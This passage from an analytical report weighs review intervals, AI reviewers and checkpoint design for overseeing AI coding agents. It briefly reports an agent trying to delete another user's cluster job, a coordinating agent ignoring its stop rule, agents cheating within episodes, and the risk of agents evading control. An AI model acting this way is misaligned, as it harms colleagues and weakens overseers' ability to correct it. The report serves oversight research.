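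Some teams stop reading the code altogether. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. In the project it examines, the person in charge also delegated review to agents because reading all the code was unrealistic.

Idle agents create a different pressure, because a job takes more days when they wait overnight for reviewers. With 2-hour intervals, daytime reviewers and no queue, the invoicing agents complete four stretches a day. The job takes five working days, plus a last review on the sixth morning. A single 40-hour run that starts at 9 a.m. on Monday is ready for review on Wednesday morning, so it looks three working days faster. But if errors occur every 8 hours on average, the long run has less than a 1% chance of being error-free, and the reviewer could keep only about the first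 8 hours of work on average. The manager notices the idle nights immediately but doesn't find out about the wasted work until Wednesday.

Competition between suppliers may also lengthen episodes. Anthropic's announcement of auto mode promotes it partly by how long it lets agents run, and presents longer uninterrupted work as a way to get more from its newest models. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the computing that the automated check uses. The same announcement compares the product's resistance to malicious instructions with that of OpenAI's Codex, so suppliers evidently compete on safety too. But run length is easier to advertise than the catch rate of a customer's reviewers, which the supplier can't observe. This doesn't prove that competition caused longer runs, since a supplier without rivals would also want its customers to use its product more.

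Competition can also lengthen episodes through training. If customers prefer agents that handle long jobs well, developers have a reason to train on long jobs and to reward final results. That would lengthen the incentivized episode, and customers cannot shorten it by adding their own checkpoints.

The last source is harm that falls on someone else. When each hour that a wrong tax amount stays live does damage worth 3 agent hours, and the team counts all of that damage, the best interval on the invoicing job is 1 hour. If the team bears a third of the damage and its customers bear the rest, the best interval for the team is 1.4 hours. If the team bears none, it is 2 hours. This can happen even when the team is careful, because the longer interval will look better in its own records.

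An agent's mistakes can harm the user's colleagues. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job on a computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else, and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed auto mode to block such actions. Short training episodes are meant to guard against a harm that could affect many more people, which is an agent with long-range goals evading control. Most of those people would have had no part in choosing the interval, and no customer budgets for that risk.

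### What holds companies back

Liability can correct part of this by making the firm pay for damage it would otherwise ignore. In the tax example, full liability would bring the cheapest interval back to 1 hour. Liability works less well when victims can't trace the harm to an agent, or when the loss is more than the firm could pay. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto, whom Vorwerck interviewed, sees responsibility as personal: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." When he works on live infrastructure, he switches out of auto mode and verifies each action.

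Legal duties of oversight apply more narrowly. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and that organisations using such systems assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. The Act doesn't set a maximum time between reviews, and it doesn't list writing an invoicing program as a high-risk use.

Anthropic argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It proposes that rules focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the poor record of permission prompts supports it. The argument is weaker against handoff reviews, where a person judges a whole stretch of work. An unattended overnight run would also fail Anthropic's own test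 unless something can wake a person.

Customers also set their own rules. According to Vorwerck, Nuro couldn't skip permissions entirely because of the security and legal risks, and its engineers block the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. The rules Vorwerck describes restrict what an agent may do, but none limits how long it may run.

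In August, Anthropic left auto mode off by default for Enterprise accounts and for access through its API and cloud partners, so that administrators could review the change. It planned to make auto mode the default for them within about a month. In October, it was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before the new default reached them.

Not all developers want fewer checks. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Of these, 11 preferred to check in at key milestones, and only 2 wanted to hear from the agent solely when something risky or unexpected happened. The most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. The sample is small, but it suggests that some customers would pay for well-placed checkpoints.

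### When longer runs are simply efficient

If agents have improved, that alone could explain longer runs. An agent that makes fewer errors wastes less work between reviews, and reviewing it as often as before would waste the reviewer's time. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. But its employees know the tool unusually well, and Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

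Some work also suits long runs because the agent can measure its own progress. Nuro's overnight agents try to improve scores on a set of driving evaluations, so many bad ideas show up as lower scores before a person looks at them. The invoicing job has no similar score to show whether the rounding rule is the one the tax authority requires.

In *SWE-chat*, sessions in which developers left nearly all the coding to an agent cost a median of $2.71 per 100 lines that reached the project, compared with $0.92 when the developer and agent wrote the code together. They also took 10.7 minutes instead of 5.5 and introduced about three times as many security flaws per line. The tasks may have differed, and the timings leave out any coding people did outside the session, which probably makes the shared work look faster than it was. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that less human involvement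 saves money or time.

The longest turns grew from 25 to 45 minutes in about three months, a factor of 1.8, but that doesn't show whether efficiency explains the growth. If reliability doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's latest time horizons suggest, the square-root rule predicts a factor of 1.3 and the free-agent rule predicts 1.8. The match with the free-agent rule is probably a coincidence, because the median didn't change and the longest turns became shorter again after January.

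A single team can more easily check whether its own longer interval is justified. For reliability alone to justify moving the invoicing agent from 2-hour to 8-hour intervals, M would have to rise from 8 hours to 128, because the interval grows with the square root of M. A sixteenfold rise in the value of human time relative to agent time would also justify the move, as would a fourfold rise in both M and that ratio. If the team finds no such change in its records, the interval is longer because no one is on duty at night, because the supplier set it as the default, or because the damage will fall on someone else. Even an improvement that large doesn't raise the limit on episode length.

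## Lowering the review load while keeping episodes short

An episode can end without a person reviewing it. Episode length and the checkpoint interval have been equal on the invoicing job so far, but they can be set separately if a person reviews the work only after several episodes.

If the team keeps 30-minute episodes but reviews the work after every fourth one, the job still has 80 episodes but needs only 20 reviews. Each review covers 2 hours of work and takes 21 minutes, so human time falls from 22 hours to 7.

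### What the split keeps and what it gives up

When a job chains four 30-minute episodes, a developer who trains a model on it can keep the incentivized episode at 30 minutes by grading each episode separately. A single grade for all four would lengthen it to 2 hours. Waiting until the end of the 2 hours to give four separate grades is not much safer, because by then the reviewer has seen how the earlier work turned out.

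The developer could use an automated grader to score every episode as it ends. Between human reviews, the model would learn whatever earns a high score from the grader. A short horizon doesn't prevent cheating within a single episode, as some agents in the MONA experiments showed. Alternatively, the developer could have a person grade a random quarter of the episodes as they end and train only on those grades. Grading then takes about 5.5 hours per job, but the model gets a quarter as much feedback.

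A company that runs the model but doesn't train it gains less from the split, since the episode length it chooses doesn't change what the model learned to plan for. Four agents in a row can also do as much damage in 2 hours as one agent could, so a limit based on possible damage has to apply to the time between human reviews.

Errors also spread further. A wrong rounding rule introduced in the first half hour passes through three more agents before anyone checks the work, and expected rework over the job rises from 1.25 hours to 5 hours.

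Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents on chains of requests with nobody checking the handoffs. The 280 chains, each 20 requests long, came from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request began in a fresh conversation, with the code left by the previous request. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but 51% of the chains.

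Much of that drop is ordinary compounding, since a 5% failure rate per request leaves only 36% of 20-request chains with no failure. But undetected mistakes also made later work worse. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often, and the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. When an outside check had confirmed the earlier code, the agents built on it almost as well as on code written by people.

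### Approving a plan before work starts

A person can review a plan before the first episode, when there is no work to lose. This mainly guards against the agent misunderstanding the job. If q is the probability of a misunderstanding, and the team already moves its first checkpoint forward to allow for it, the remaining expected loss is

qL* − q²M/2

At q = 10%, that is about 10 minutes on the invoicing job, so a 15-minute plan review would take more time than it saved by preventing misunderstandings alone. At q = 25%, it would break even.

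A plan can also lower v, the reading time per agent hour. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found code much easier to review when it followed a specification the developer had worked out beforehand. If an approved plan cuts v from 3 minutes to 2, it saves 40 minutes over the job. It may also raise M, because the plan is the only thing all 80 agents share. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers put extra effort into planning to reduce later supervision, and kept the plan visible throughout because agents tended to lose sight of the product's direction. Neither study measured the time saved.

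Plans often need correcting. Users of Claude Code reject far more plans than permission prompts, and Abdo and Brom (2026) found a similar pattern in their own projects, described in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. An AI reviewer read each planning document, and then a person had to approve it before the next stage began. On first reading, the reviewer reported a defect serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 documents. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of those defects would have caused trouble.

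Reviewers can miss errors when they treat an approved plan as a record of what the agent did. Several developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* judged finished work largely by whether the plan looked good. Their reviews were quick, but the catch rate d falls if the agent departs from the plan. For example, the invoicing plan could specify the correct rounding rule while the code uses the wrong one.

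### Handoff notes and regular reviewers

A good handoff note lowers F, the fixed time each review takes, because the reviewer has less to recall. Reducing F matters most to a team that wants a person to review every short episode. If F fell from 15 minutes to 5, reviewing all 80 episodes would take 8.7 hours instead of 22, which is not much more than the 7 hours that 20 reviews take now.

The note should help the reviewer check the work, not just understand it. Jarmak distinguishes an explanation, which gives reasons a result might be right, from evidence that could show it is wrong. A paragraph stating that the invoices follow the tax rules is an explanation. A sample invoice whose tax comes to exactly half a cent, with the expected total beside it, lets the reviewer test the claim in seconds. The note can leave out most of the log if the reviewer can still open the full log.

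How much F falls is a guess. Jarmak found no controlled comparison between handing over files and handing over a summary of the conversation. Abdo and Brom report that agents resumed interrupted work from checklists and logs, but they base this on reading individual cases.

Notes can also cut rereading. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* felt they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed something else. A list of changed files would reduce how much they need to reread, provided ordinary software compiles it rather than an agent. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the coordinating agent checked for changes that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those cases, although the rules required it to stop every time.

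Keeping the same reviewer on a chain also lowers F. If an unfamiliar reviewer needs five extra minutes, a new person at every checkpoint adds 1 hour 40 minutes to the job. Giving one person several chains on the same program may help further, since the reviewers in di Biase and colleagues' experiment spent no measurable extra time on a second request taken straight after the first. But one person tends to miss the same error twice, so a different person should do at least the final review.

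### Output that tests can check

Tests can run at the end of every episode without taking any human time. If they catch a share a of the errors, the errors left for the reviewer come M/(1 − a) hours apart, and the best checkpoint interval becomes

L* = √(2FM/(1 − a))

With a = 50%, the invoicing job needs a human review every 2.8 hours instead of every 2. The overhead falls from 10 hours to 7.7, including the time spent redoing short stretches of work that fail the tests. This ignores the time needed to write and run the tests.

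The agent shouldn't be the only one writing tests for its work. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a missed mistake, presumably because an agent that misunderstands a request tests for the wrong thing. An outside check helped, even when agents were told only that verification had failed. With that message and one attempt at repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. For the two models tested, naming the failing test once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message.

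Repairs carry some risk, since the share of chains in which an agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Occasional false alarms mattered less, as completion fell by at most 2 points when the researchers rejected one correct submission in ten.

Tests can lower the share of errors that human reviewers catch afterward. The remaining errors are ones the tests were not built to find, and a reviewer who sees every test pass has less reason to look for them. Some developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. That is reasonable only if somebody has reviewed the tests as carefully as they would have reviewed the code.

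### Reading a random sample

Instead of reviewing every fourth episode, a person could review each episode with probability f. Suppose each review covers everything since the last one. An error arises, on average, halfway through an episode of length e, and (1 − f)/f further episodes pass before a review. It therefore stays unread for

e/2 + e(1 − f)/f = e(1/f − 1/2)

The table gives the results for 30-minute episodes, ignoring the end of the job.

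| Share of episodes reviewed | Expected reviews | Average time unread, random reviews | Average time unread, evenly spaced reviews | Errors still unread after 8 episode ends, random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 0% |
| 1 in 2 | 40 | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.4% |
| 1 in 4 | 20 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 4 hours 45 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 43% |

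For the same number of reviews, random timing limits rework less well because some gaps between reviews are long. With one review in four, it adds 3.75 hours of rework to the invoicing job.

If the reviewer reads only the sampled episodes, reading time falls from 2 hours to 30 minutes, but three-quarters of the errors are in work that nobody reads. The reviewer may notice some of them later through their effects.

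A random sample measures the error rate better because it isn't skewed towards work the team already distrusts, but it has to be large. Under a rule Lijo uses, a team can be 95% confident that fewer than a share q of episodes contain an error if it checks about 3/q episodes and finds no errors. For q = 1%, that means 300 episodes. The invoicing agent makes a new error in about 6% of half-hour episodes, so it would almost certainly fail this test.

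### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every episode and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that this should be the norm, with people also reviewing risky changes. According to the paper, people approve AI-written code because it looks right and passes its tests, so their review provides no real assurance.

AI review is already common. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written, though 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed a closer look, and only 22% tracked the defects that reached users.

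The best evidence for AI reviewers comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its first five findings in 71.9% of cases, while the best model available in February did so in 47.7%. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before release, and combining their findings with the AI's would have caught 82.1%. The human figure depends on how the researchers selected the bugs, so it can't be fairly compared with the AI's.

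AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project to find. It also fell as changes got larger, which is a reason to run an AI reviewer on short episodes. Yang and colleagues support review without people only for narrow, low-stakes changes.

Cuadron and Gupta got much worse results when they asked models to accept or reject finished work. The models were right 53% of the time. Lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The agents that wrote the faulty implementations had already missed the errors in them, so these errors may have been harder to find than Yang and colleagues' bugs. Yang and colleagues also didn't score false alarms, which can take up much of a reviewer's time. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) studied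 how developers responded to CodeRabbit's comments and found that 35.8% of the issues CodeRabbit raised were false positives.

On the invoicing job, about 5 of the 80 episodes contain a new error. An AI reviewer that caught 72% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound episodes would send a person about 11 episodes, which would take 3 hours to review instead of 7. But if nobody read anything else until the end, about 18 hours of work would follow the first missed error on average. With a strict reviewer from Cuadron and Gupta's test, there would be 31 to 44 false alarms alone, and the person would spend more time than on 20 scheduled reviews.

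### When writer and reviewer make the same mistakes

Two imperfect checks work well together only if they miss different things. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. Now suppose 30% of errors come from a misreading of the tax rules that they share, and each catches six-sevenths of the rest. Each still catches 60%, but together they catch only 69%, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot cannot raise the total above 70%.

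AI models share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. An agent that misreads a tax rule is therefore likely to approve the same misreading when it reviews the code. Agreement between several AI reviewers is weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues. Passing uncertain cases from one AI judge to another may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found only small gains from doing so, because the two kinds of judge it tested tended to be wrong on the same cases.

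Using a different model as a reviewer can help catch errors if that model is good enough. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation text written by Claude. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from its being a different model. A cheap model from another company was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The result is tentative because an automated matcher decided which errors counted as found and some of the Claude records could not be verified.

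The writer's description of the code can also mislead every reviewer in the same way. In one case from Yang and colleagues, all the models approved a faulty condition because they read in both a code comment and the change description that it worked. Lijo cites a study in which removing misleading descriptions restored AI reviewers' ability to find bugs, while warning the reviewers did not. An AI reviewer on the invoicing job should therefore get the code and the tax requirements, but not the agent's account of how well it met them.

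### What AI review costs

AI review can cost more than it saves even if it works perfectly. In an October 2026 experiment, Lijo had a cheaper Claude model draft 20 financial briefs and a stronger one check them, then compared this with having the stronger model write the briefs alone. The pair cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Neither set of finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer looked up every figure in every brief but corrected nothing, because the cheaper model had made no errors.

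There were no errors to catch, so this result doesn't show that AI reviewers miss them. A team should therefore measure the writer's error rate before paying for a reviewer. A stronger writer may also be cheaper than a weaker one with a reviewer.

Claude Opus 5 took just under ten minutes per review in Yang and colleagues' test, so reviewing all 80 episodes of the invoicing job would take about 13 hours of agent time. Because a person already reviews the work every 2 hours, catching 72% of errors at the end of the episode where they occur would save less than 3 hours of rework. Running the AI reviewer only before each of the 20 human reviews would take a little over 3 hours. It would no longer catch errors early, but it could raise the human review's catch rate by pointing out things the person might miss.

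AI review of every episode makes more sense if human time is very expensive, the AI reviewer is much faster, or missed errors cost far more than rework.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A flag saves human time only if the person can act on it quickly. A bare risk score forces the reviewer to repeat the AI's search or take its word. Jarmak's rule for messages from a group of agents is that each one must:

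- name the outcome at stake;
- ask a question that the person can answer in one line;
- list the options;
- recommend one of them;
- explain why the system can't decide by itself.

The invoicing agent might report that the old program and the tax authority's rule treat half-cent amounts differently. It would ask which the new program should follow, recommend the tax authority's rule, and explain that following it would change totals customers have already seen. A person who knows the business would need far less than F to answer. Jarmak also wants every flag to include what has stopped and what will restart it, and to have a named owner with the power to reject the work. Jarmak has not measured whether such messages save time or catch more errors.

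People still have to read some of the work that the AI reviewer didn't flag, because checking only flagged cases shows how many alarms are false but not how many errors were missed. Jarmak recommends including the kinds of work where the AI reviewer is most likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the team's normal mix. Reading ordinary work may also help human reviewers stay familiar enough with the program to recognise an unusual case.

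The sample of unflagged episodes has to be larger than most teams would expect. With a 72% catch rate, about 2% of unflagged invoicing episodes would still contain an error. If a reviewer read 50 of them and found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, barely below the 6% expected without an AI reviewer. A team with 20 agents that read 5% of its unflagged episodes would need about a month to read 300. Until then, it should keep its scheduled human reviews and review flagged episodes in addition.
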